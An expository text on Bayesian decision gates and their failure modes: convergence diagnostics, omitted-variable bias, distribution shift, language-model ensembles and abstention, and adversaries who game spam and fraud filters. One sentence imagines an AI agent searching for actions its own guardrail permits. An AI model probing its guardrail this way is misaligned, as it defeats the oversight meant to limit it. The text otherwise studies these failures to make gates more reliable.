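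A gate can often calculate the risk for each draw instead of simulating an outcome. In the restart script example, where the risk is 2%, each posterior draw is a possible failure rate. Averaging 4,000 of these rates gives the risk with a relative error of about 1%, compared with about 11% if the gate simulates one restart per draw and counts the failures. This method doesn't help when estimating, for example, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 5%, because each draw is still counted only as above 5% or not.

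### Approximations that are too narrow

MCMC is too slow for some gates. Variational inference is a faster alternative that searches a family of simple distributions for the member q closest to the posterior p. It usually measures closeness by the KL divergence KL(q, p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. This penalises q heavily for covering places where p is low, but only lightly for leaving out places where p is high, so q is often too narrow.

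Suppose two parameters have a bell-shaped posterior with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the approximation treats them as independent. The best such approximation has the right averages, but its standard deviations are √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. If an action does harm when the first parameter is more than 2 above its average, the posterior probability of harm is 2.3%. Under the approximation, it is about 1 in 450,000, so a gate with a 1-in-10,000 threshold would permit an action whose risk is more than 200 times the limit. R-hat would not detect this error, because sets of independent draws from the approximation agree with one another.

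One remedy is to use the approximation only to propose moves and let MCMC accept or reject them. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, studies how many iterations this takes. With many parameters, the logarithm of that number is roughly KL(p, q). In the example above, KL(p, q) is 3.4, so each further pair of parameters like this one eventually multiplies the number of iterations by about 31.

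Brown also proves that a run can pass the diagnostics even when it is far too short. Suppose no proposal lands in a certain region. The run is then identical, draw for draw, to one for a posterior that differs only in that region. If the sampler works well for that other posterior, the diagnostics pass, because they are computed from the same draws. If the approximation gives the region a probability of 1 in a million, four chains of 1,000 draws miss it 99.6% of the time, however much of the true posterior lies there. Brown shows that under conditions like these, the probability that R-hat passes while every chain's estimate is wrong approaches 1.

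Two different posteriors can thus produce the same draws. Similarly, two different causal processes can produce the same data, and even a perfect computation won't show which one did.

### A harmful treatment that looks helpful

Suppose a hospital's software decides whether to raise the usual dose of a drug. It has 10,000 records of dose and recovery, and approves the increase if the posterior probability that a higher dose improves recovery is above 99%. Doctors gave higher doses to fitter patients, who recover better anyway, but the records don't include fitness.

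Let D be the dose, Z fitness and Y recovery, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The true process is

Y = −0.3D + Z + noise

and the covariance between dose and fitness is 0.5. The drug therefore does harm, because each extra unit of dose lowers recovery by 0.3. The software fits a model without Z:

Y = τD + noise

With plenty of data, the estimate of τ approaches the covariance of Y and D divided by the variance of D:

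−0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = +0.2

In general, the bias from omitting a variable is the variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the slope from regressing that variable on the treatment. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) extends this formula into tools for judging how much an omitted variable could matter.

With 10,000 records, the posterior for τ is bell-shaped and centered around +0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Zero is about 20 standard deviations below the estimate, so the gate approves a harmful change with near certainty. MCMC samples this posterior easily and would give an R-hat of 1.00.

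More data make this worse. The table assumes an estimate of exactly +0.2 and a flat prior.

| Records | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that a higher dose helps | Standard deviations between the estimate and the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 74% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | over 99.99% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | over 99.99% | 51 |

The gate would block the change with 100 records and permit it with 1,000. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in *sensemakr*, a software tutorial, that standard errors shrink in proportion to the square root of the sample size, while the bias stays the same.

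Observational studies linked hormone therapy after the menopause to less heart disease, and many doctors prescribed it partly for that reason. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, stopped its test of oestrogen plus progestin early because the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The women who took the hormones had more heart disease than those who took a placebo. In the observational studies, women who chose the therapy were already healthier on average. Researchers still debate how much of the contradiction this explains, partly because many women in the trial started treatment at an older age.

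Bayes' theorem isn't at fault here, since a classical confidence interval for the dose would also be narrow and centred on +0.2. But Bayesian gates are usually defended on the grounds that the posterior accounts for everything uncertain, and it doesn't account for a cause that the model leaves out.

### Why checks on the model pass too

Other checks do examine the model, and they can catch many wrong likelihoods. For example, a normal model for fat-tailed landing errors predicts far too few extreme values. There is no such mismatch here if all the variables are normally distributed, because dose and recovery then have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2, which the fitted model reproduces exactly. The model describes the records correctly and is wrong only about what would happen if the hospital changed the dose.

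A posterior predictive check simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Here the simulated records have the same averages, spreads and correlation as the real ones, so the check passes no matter how many features the analyst compares.

Cross-validation fits the model to some of the records and tests its predictions on the rest. It would reject the true effect, a slope of −0.3, because that slope predicts recovery with an average squared error of 1.21, compared with 0.96 for a slope of +0.2. The +0.2 slope predicts better because patients who received high doses in the records tended to be fitter, and the slope includes that association.

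A change that increases the bias can even improve the cross-validation score. Suppose the patient's clinic explains half the variation in dose, because some clinics prescribe more than others, but is otherwise unrelated to fitness or recovery. Adding the clinic to the model lowers the prediction error from 0.96 to 0.71 but raises the estimated effect of the dose from +0.2 to +0.7. This happens because adjusting for the clinic removes variation in dose that is unrelated to fitness and leaves the part that depends on fitness. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that including variables indiscriminately can create or amplify bias.

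Simulation-based calibration runs the software on many data sets simulated from the prior and the model. If the posteriors are correct, Bayes' theorem guarantees that the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the posterior draws, and the test checks whether this holds. The survey *Sampling the Funnel* recommends the test for models with funnels because it can detect biased sampling when R-hat looks fine. The test never uses the real records, so it can't detect a cause that is missing from them.

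Passing a computational check therefore supports only a narrow conclusion. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a Bayesian analysis that uses comparison patients from outside the trial, where omitted variables are an obvious danger. All its R-hat values are at or below 1.002. The paper concludes from these values that the sampling was precise enough, and it examines the other assumptions separately.

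### How strong would the omitted variable have to be?

If the hospital knew that fitness mattered, it could record fitness. Sensitivity analysis is for causes that nobody has measured. The analyst calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible.

Cinelli and Hazlett measure strength by shares of variation. Let R_D be the share of the variation in the treatment that the omitted variable explains, and R_Y the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that the treatment leaves over. The size of the bias is then

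√( R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D) ) × s_Y / s_D

where s_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome after allowing for the treatment, and s_D is the standard deviation of the treatment. If the model includes other recorded variables, all these quantities apply to the variation that those variables don't explain. In the dose example, fitness explains 25% of the variation in dose and 78% of the remaining variation in recovery, which gives the bias of 0.5.

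The hospital doesn't know those two percentages, but it can calculate the robustness value. This is the share that an omitted variable would have to explain, both of the treatment and of the remaining outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If the treatment explains a share R of the outcome, and f² = R/(1 − R), then

robustness value = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

The dose explains 4% of recovery, so the robustness value is 18.4%. The table compares this with the example in the *sensemakr* tutorial, a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur. Those injured in attacks on their villages were, on average, more in favour of peace.

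| | Dose example | Darfur survey |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 0.20 | 0.097 |
| Standard error | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| Robustness value | 18.4% | 13.9% |
| Robustness value for losing significance at the 5% level | 16.8% | 7.6% |
| Share of the outcome that the treatment explains | 4% | 2.2% |

The dose example has the higher robustness values, even though its conclusion is false. A robustness value can't show whether an omitted variable exists. It only gives people a specific question to argue about, in this case whether anything missing from the records could explain about 18% of the variation in both dose and recovery. A doctor who knows how colleagues choose doses could probably say yes.

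Comparing a possible omitted variable with recorded ones can help with this judgement. In Darfur, attackers singled out women for sexual violence, and gender was also strongly related to attitudes. An omitted variable as strong as gender would lower the estimate only from 0.097 to 0.075. One three times as strong would lower it to 0.030, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But an omitted variable only a fifth as strong as the respondent's village would reverse the estimate's sign, taking it to −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues consider this unlikely, because attackers targeted some villages much more than others and the analysis already adjusts for village. These comparisons assume the analyst can say which recorded variables are stronger than anything left out.

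A gate could require a minimum robustness value, but this would cause more false blocks. With a minimum of 10%, it would block any treatment whose correlation with the outcome is below about 0.1, even one that helps, no matter how many records the gate had. Few researchers use these methods. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that drew causal conclusions without a randomised experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

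### Putting the omitted variable in the prior

A Bayesian can instead treat the bias as another unknown and give it a prior. Suppose the hospital uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 10,000 records and a flat prior on the true effect, the posterior for the effect is centred on +0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that a higher dose helps is then 75%, so the gate blocks the change. The 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to +0.79, which includes the true effect of −0.3.

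With ten million records, the probability would still be 75%. The data determine only the sum of the true effect and the bias, so how that sum is split between them depends on the prior. To reach 99%, the hospital would have to assume a standard deviation of at most 0.086 for the bias, which its own doctors could dispute.

*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) provides Stan code for such analyses. One example uses invented data on 300 patients, in which a treatment appears to lower the chance of remission by 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 23 to 39. Oganisian then adds an unrecorded variable, the patient's toxicity level before treatment, and varies how strongly it is linked to treatment and remission. The interval reaches zero when one extra standard deviation of toxicity multiplies the odds of treatment by about 2.7 and divides the odds of remission by the same factor.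 Oganisian considers links of this strength fairly typical, so the result is fragile even though its original interval was far from zero.

*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also gives the strength of the omitted variable a probability distribution. It adapts an older method, which finds the minimum strength needed to explain away a result, to calculate a posterior measure of how robust the result is. This suits a gate that compares a probability with a threshold, but reporting a single number can make it hard to see how much of the answer comes from the prior. Oganisian recommends showing the results for a grid of possible strengths.

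All these priors assume something about the form of the omitted variable. Oganisian's example assumes it has a bell-shaped distribution, is unrelated to the recorded variables and has a simple effect on the odds. Cinelli and Hazlett's method needs fewer such assumptions and also covers several omitted variables acting together. However, it applies to linear regression and doesn't by itself produce a probability.

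### Negative controls and experiments

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but the omitted variable can. The hospital could check whether the dose appears to improve scores on a fitness test that patients took before they received the drug. If the test score rises by 0.8 for each unit of fitness, the same regression would give an estimated effect of 0.4. This would reveal the problem, because the drug can't have affected a test taken before it was given.

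A negative control that shows no effect is weaker evidence, because the test might not depend on whatever the records leave out. Cinelli and Hazlett make this point about placebo tests, a broader group that includes negative controls. Using the control to correct the estimate also requires an assumption about how strongly the omitted variable affects each outcome. Subtracting 0.4 from +0.2 gives −0.2, which has the right sign but is too close to zero, because fitness affects the test less than it affects recovery.

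A randomised experiment removes the bias. If the hospital assigns doses at random, dose and fitness are no longer related, and the estimate approaches −0.3 even though nobody records fitness. With 200 patients and the same spread of doses, the standard error would be about 0.08, so the true effect would be almost four standard errors below zero. For this question, those 200 patients are more useful than the 10,000 records. The experiment assumes that patients take the dose they are assigned, that dropouts don't distort the comparison, and that the patients resemble those whose treatment the gate will later decide. It may also be unethical or too slow, and it exposes some people to the harm the gate is supposed to prevent.

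The hospital can waste the experiment by adding its results to the old records and fitting the same model to everything. The records far outnumber the trial patients, so the combined estimate would be about +0.19. If the model instead includes a bias term for the old records, with the prior above, the estimate becomes −0.27 and the probability that a higher dose helps falls to about 1 in 6,000.

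## Bayesian uncertainty when conditions change

A randomised trial measures a drug's effect on the patients who took part. A gate that uses the result decides about later patients, who may be older, sicker or infected with a new strain. Such differences between the conditions that produced the data and those in which a gate operates are called distribution shift.

People often choose Bayesian methods with changing conditions in mind. They hope the posterior will be wide wherever the data provide little information, so that the gate blocks the action or refers it to a person. Whether the posterior widens in this way depends on what has changed.

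### Three kinds of change

Let x be what the gate observes before it decides, such as a patient's age and test results, and let y be the outcome.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still leads to each outcome with the same probability as before. For example, a hospital might start treating a larger share of elderly patients, who respond to a drug exactly as the elderly patients in its trial did.

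In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. If the new base rate is known, Bayes' theorem can correct for this by multiplying each case's odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a gate blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and it learned from data in which 1 action in 1,000 was harmful. It gives some action a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm and permits it. If harmful actions have become ten times as common, the correct figure is about 1 in 2,000, and the gate should have blocked the action.

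In concept drift, the relation between input and outcome changes. Once a bacterium becomes resistant, the same dose no longer cures the same patient.

### What makes a posterior wider

Bayesian linear regression shows which of these changes a posterior can reflect. Suppose cargo lengthens a delivery drone's landing by w metres per kilogram, plus random variation with a known standard deviation σ of 1 metre. The prior for w is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation τ of 10. After n landings with cargoes x₁ to xₙ, the posterior variance of w is

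V = 1 / [ (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/σ² + 1/τ² ]

and the predicted extra distance for a new cargo x has variance

σ² + x²V

The measured distances appear in neither formula. They determine where the posterior is centred, but its width depends only on the cargoes.

After 100 test landings with 1 kilogram, the standard deviation of w is 0.1. The standard deviation of the prediction is 1.0 metre for another 1-kilogram cargo, 1.4 metres for 10 kilograms and 3.2 metres for 30. A gate can use this increase to block landings with unfamiliar loads. The model still treats the effect as proportional to the weight, so the standard deviation doesn't account for a drone that becomes unstable above 20 kilograms.

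Suppose the tests put w at 2 and the landing site has room for 5 extra metres. With a 1-kilogram cargo, the predicted chance of overshooting is 0.14%. The brakes then wear down, and w rises to 4. The real chance is now 16%, but the gate still computes 0.14% because the cargo resembles those in the tests as closely as before.

Updating on new landings only partly corrects the estimate. After 100 more landings with the worn brakes, the posterior is centred on 3, halfway between the old and new values. Its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.07, so both values are 14 standard deviations from the centre. The computed chance of overshooting is 2.3%. If the model also estimated the noise, combining landings from before and after the wear would raise that estimate, and the computed chance would rise to about 8%, which is still half the real risk.

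### Far from the data

A Gaussian process puts a prior on whole functions instead of assuming a straight line. Its kernel sets the correlation between the function's values at any two inputs. Under the common squared-exponential kernel, the correlation at distance d is e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. After a single exact measurement, 63% of the prior variance remains at one length scale away, and 98% remains at two length scales. Far from all the data, the prediction therefore returns to the prior. This protects a gate only if the prior is cautious. With a prior centred on low risk, the gate would permit actions for which there is no data.

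Neural networks can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU network computes layers of weighted sums and replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. This makes its output piecewise linear, so if the input keeps moving in one direction, the score for some class usually keeps growing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always leads to high confidence. If the log odds of "safe" are 0.5x, the probability of "safe" is 73% at x = 2 and 99.995% at x = 20.

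A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on its weights and averages its predictions over their posterior. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even a rough normal approximation to this posterior keeps the confidence below a limit. In the example above, if the slope of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.25, the probability levels off at about 98%, which is the probability that the slope is positive. But the limit rises as the posterior narrows. About six times as much data from the same region would cut the standard deviation to 0.1, and the probability of "unsafe" far from the data could then fall to 1 in 3.5 million.

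Exact computation doesn't remove the problem. Very wide networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, whose posterior can be calculated exactly. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) finds that the kernels of common network designs give uncertainties that don't reflect where the training inputs lie. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) reports behaviour consistent with this in ordinary networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

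### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if we knew the process exactly, such as the drone's 1-metre variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, such as the uncertainty about w. It is usually measured by how much the plausible models disagree, calculated as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. A gate could use this distinction to decide whether more data would help.

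The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Suppose only two models remain plausible, one predicting with certainty that an action is safe and the other that it is unsafe. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it is defined as disagreement between models, and close to zero if it is defined as the number of models still plausible.

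Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with its usual definition as uncertainty that more data remove. In a medical version of Young's example, all the records come from adults, who each have a 50% chance of recovery. In children, recovery depends entirely on whether the disease has a certain mutation, which makes no difference in adults. A million more adult records would leave the prediction for a child at 50%, but the outcome of one treated child would settle it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. A gate that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of its usual data may never resolve it.

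The model had no variable for the worn brakes, so neither category covers them. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological" uncertainty for doubt about whether the variables and the type of model are adequate.

### Early experiments on image classifiers

The best-known tests of Bayesian uncertainty under shift date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks much smaller than today's. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. This is covariate shift, because the distortions change the images but not their correct labels.

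The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, across the distorted versions. Recalibration rescales a network's confidence using held-out data. Dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
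|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Recalibrated network | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Ensembles did best overall, and five models were enough to get most of the benefit, but every method became less reliable as the test data shifted further from the training data. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't mean good calibration on shifted data. For a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, the recalibrated probabilities were worse under shift than the original ones.

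In one test, classifiers trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA were given a mixture that included 60 classes absent from their training data. Even for the best method, predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. If a gate accepted predictions at that confidence under similar conditions, more than a third of them could be wrong.

These methods only approximate the posterior, so a Bayesian could blame the approximation for their failures. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips. For CIFAR-10, the run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. About 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R-hat (a measure of convergence) below 1.1, although some weights clearly hadn't converged.

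On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than every alternative, including an ensemble of 50 networks. But its closer approximation to the posterior made its predictions less robust. On distorted images it was the worst of the five methods compared, and when the distortion was severe, even a single conventionally trained network beat it.

### Inputs that never varied in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain this result in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and are stored as zero. The network multiplies each of these zeros by a weight, so the weight has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of the weight, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

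If noise then brightens the corners, the network multiplies the new pixel values by weights drawn at random from the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels each read 0.5 and the weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.3. Together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.5 × √100 = 1.5 to each unit in the next layer. Conventional training, which looks for the single most probable set of weights, sets the corner weights to zero, where the prior is highest, so the corners don't affect the network's output.

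The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs stays constant in training. Suppose a linear model predicts a machine's temperature from two sensors that always agreed in training. The data determine that the two weights add up to 1, but not the individual weights. With independent standard normal priors, each weight has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If one sensor fails and reads 0 while the other reads 10, the model predicts 5, with a standard deviation of 7. The prediction is poor, but the gate can use the large standard deviation to flag it as unreliable.

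In a neural network, random weights can shift the average prediction as well as spread the predictions out. A ReLU unit with an input of zero outputs zero, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to the input raises the average output to 0.6, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later layers pass such errors on. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, the HMC average was right 44% of the time and a conventionally trained network 69%, although the HMC average was over five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

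Ensembles largely avoid this problem because each member is a conventionally trained network. Their robustness is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian inference itself, even though many researchers regard ensembles as an approximation to it.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A gate could still use a fragile model if it reliably recognised unfamiliar inputs and blocked them. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. They usually score it by the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the 2021 HMC experiment, the Bayesian network's confidence scored 0.88 at telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. A conventional ensemble scored 0.85, and a specialised method scored 0.99.

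Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence is the wrong signal for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs can assign high confidence to an aeroplane that shares features with one of them, and it can correctly assign low confidence to a familiar but ambiguous photograph.

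In tests of 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the methods based on confidence also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting more than 90% of examples from two other datasets.

Epistemic uncertainty can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs even when it is separated from aleatoric uncertainty, because the posterior narrows as familiar data accumulates. In one experiment, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

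Modelling the inputs themselves has a different flaw, which is that an input's probability under familiar conditions doesn't show whether it came from new ones. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar readings follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings makes 3 and −3 equally improbable. But 3 is about 55 times as likely under the new conditions as under the old, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. Telling them apart requires some idea of what the new conditions look like. Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier helps only when its training examples resemble the inputs the gate later receives.

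### Ensembles of language models

Work on large language models has strengthened the case for ensembles but made it more expensive to act on. Kirsch (2024) found in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement between networks shrinks as they grow, possibly because a large network already works like an ensemble of smaller ones. This seems to be a problem for a gate that relies on disagreement.

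Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's avoidable error such disagreement reveals. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss is the average negative log probability it gives to what actually comes next. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly random. For the rest,

avoidable loss of an average member = disagreement + avoidable loss of the ensemble

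The second term is invisible to the ensemble, because it includes every error that all the members share.

Across several model families, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by roughly 17% to 37% and the avoidable error that disagreement does not reveal by roughly 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models, although the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how random text is. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, which is useful for gating decisions.

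These results apply to models trained separately from the start, which few organisations can afford at the largest sizes. Copies that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and those that share 90% lose an estimated 82%. A method called LoRA needs less compute because it trains only a small set of extra weights on top of a finished model, but LoRA ensembles showed only a quarter to half as much disagreement as full copies that branched at the same late point.

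Young also points out that under one idealised kind of training, disagreement falls to zero while real uncertainty remains, because every member learns the same correct average. In the medical example, every member would give the child a 50% chance of recovery. A gate that compares this 50% with a threshold would still work, but one that uses only disagreement would treat the case as certain.

Bayesian versions of LoRA need even less computation, but they also lose calibration under large shifts. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One of them, C-LoRA, had a calibration error of 6.5% on science questions like those it had trained on. Its accuracy fell from 87% on those questions to 46% on chemistry and 40% on physics, and its calibration error rose to 26% and 30%. *Bayesian-LoRA*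 (2026) reports that training the uncertainty together with the model works better under large shifts than adding it afterwards, but calibration errors of 11% to 17% remained on computing, law and health questions.

### Language models that abstain

A language model that declines to answer when unsure also acts as a gate, although most such models don't compute a posterior. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22%. It gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

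Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its net score of 54, this implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. It is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Some models have therefore become quite good at abstaining, and the most knowledgeable model isn't necessarily the safest.

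Such tests don't show whether abstention still works when conditions change. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested whether models that pick out names in financial text have low confidence when they make mistakes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, one model's confidence scored 0.92 on familiar text but only 0.63 and 0.62 on two unfamiliar kinds. A second model scored lower on familiar text, at 0.80, but fell less, to 0.69 and 0.72. Confidence based on repeating a question and counting how often the answers agreed was better calibrated, but on unfamiliar text the model could still give the same wrong answer consistently.

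How a model is trained to abstain affects how well it does so on unfamiliar questions. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found that rewarding models only for verifiably correct answers made them worse at choosing which unfamiliar questions to answer. A method that trained them directly to rank their answers by reliability kept its advantage on new subjects, even though another method was better calibrated on familiar ones. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports calibration gains that carried over from mathematics to science and trivia questions.

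These results suggest that learned confidence doesn't always fail under shift, but operators can't assume that a threshold will transfer. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from labelled examples, have the same problem. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds chosen on one set of questions stopped two models from answering any of the questions in another.

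Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that called for abstaining and found that even reasoning models struggled. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models could often detect the problem but answered anyway. In those cases, better uncertainty estimates would not have been enough, because the models weren't acting on problems they could already detect.

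### Better priors, models of change and alarms

A defender of Bayesian inference can blame these failures on the models' assumptions rather than on Bayes' rule. The network's prior treated the corner pixels as potentially important, and the drone's model assumed that brakes never wear. Models that allowed for irrelevant pixels and worn brakes would give sensible answers. This is a fair account of the HMC failure, since conventional training found a robust set of weights within the same model. But someone has to think of a possibility before a model can allow for it, as with the missing fair-coin model.

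Izmailov and colleagues propose a data-aware prior as a remedy. It gives weights a small prior variance in directions where the training inputs hardly varied, so the network ignores a bright corner, as a conventional one does. This prior made HMC competitive with ensembles in several tests, but it didn't help against every distortion. Priors with heavier tails have also been proposed, but they did not solve the problem.

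A data-aware prior can also remove a useful warning. In the example with two sensors, it would fix both weights near 0.5. When one sensor failed, the model would still predict 5, but with a narrow interval instead of a standard deviation of 7. A prediction that ignores strange inputs may be useful when the gate must act anyway, but a gate that can stop and request help has to detect those inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) keeps the warning by letting the prior depend on the new inputs as well, which increases the uncertainty far from the training data. But fitting this prior requires examples of shifted inputs.

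To handle concept drift, the model has to let the relation itself change. Suppose w takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 before each of the drone's landings. With 1-kilogram cargoes, the standard deviation of w at the next landing then levels off at about 0.32 instead of shrinking towards zero. After the brakes wear down, the estimate moves halfway from 2 to 4 within 7 landings, and 90% of the way within 23. But the prediction for a 10-kilogram cargo now has a standard deviation of 3.4 metres instead of 1.4, so the gate will block more harmless landings. That standard deviation still depends on the cargoes and the assumed rate of change, not on the measured distances.

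Drift alarms check for change directly. An alarm that compares recent inputs with the training data can work before outcomes are known, but it would miss the worn brakes, because the cargoes stay the same. It would also sound for many harmless changes. An alarm on prediction errors can detect the worn brakes. One that sounds when the last ten errors average more than 1 metre will almost certainly sound by the tenth landing after the change, but the drone has an 82% chance of overshooting at least once by that tenth landing. Any given ten landings without a change have only a 0.2% chance of setting off the alarm.

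The delay is much longer when the only recorded outcome is a rare disaster, because hundreds of actions can pass without a failure even after the risk has risen tenfold. Operators can shorten the delay by also recording something that worsens before a disaster, such as landing distance before a crash.

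## Inputs and data chosen by an adversary

A spammer or a fraudster reacts to a gate's rule by looking for inputs that it permits and sending those, whereas a drone's brakes wear down in the same way whatever rule its gate uses. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), an early study of the problem, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues point out that methods for tracking changing conditions don't solve it, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. The adversary could also be an AI agent that searches for actions its own guardrail allows.

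### Why the likelihood stops being right

To compute the probability of harm, a gate needs the rate at which harmful actions produce the input it has received. It estimates this rate from past cases, so it treats each new input as if it came from the same source as those cases.

Imagine a payment system in which 1 payment in 100 is fraudulent. A certain pattern of small purchases appears in 1 in 10 honest payments but only 1 in 1,000 fraudulent ones. For a payment that fits the pattern, the probability of fraud is

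(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 1 in 10,000

A gate with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 permits it. If all the fraudsters discover this and adopt the pattern, the 0.001 in the formula should become 1, and the true probability rises to about 9%, but the gate still computes 1 in 10,000. Its prior, likelihood and arithmetic were correct when the company built it, and tests on past payments would show good calibration. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, gives a similar example of fraudsters who learn that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

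A more cautious prior or a stricter threshold changes which inputs get through, but an adversary who finds a harmful input that still gets through can keep using it.

### How innocent words outweigh suspicious ones

Spam filters were the first Bayesian gates to face this problem on a large scale. The usual filter, called naive Bayes, assumes that words occur independently of one another once we know whether a message is junk. The evidence then adds up word by word:

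log odds of junk = log prior odds + sum over words of log [ P(word | junk) / P(word | legitimate) ]

In a naive Bayes spam filter, each word changes the odds that a message is junk by a fixed factor, whatever the other words are. If those odds are a million to 1, a spammer can leave the junk text in place and add five words that are each four times as common in legitimate mail. Each added word divides the odds by 4, which brings them down to about 977 to 1. The filter that Sahami and colleagues described would deliver this message, because its 99.9% threshold blocked only messages with odds above 999 to 1.

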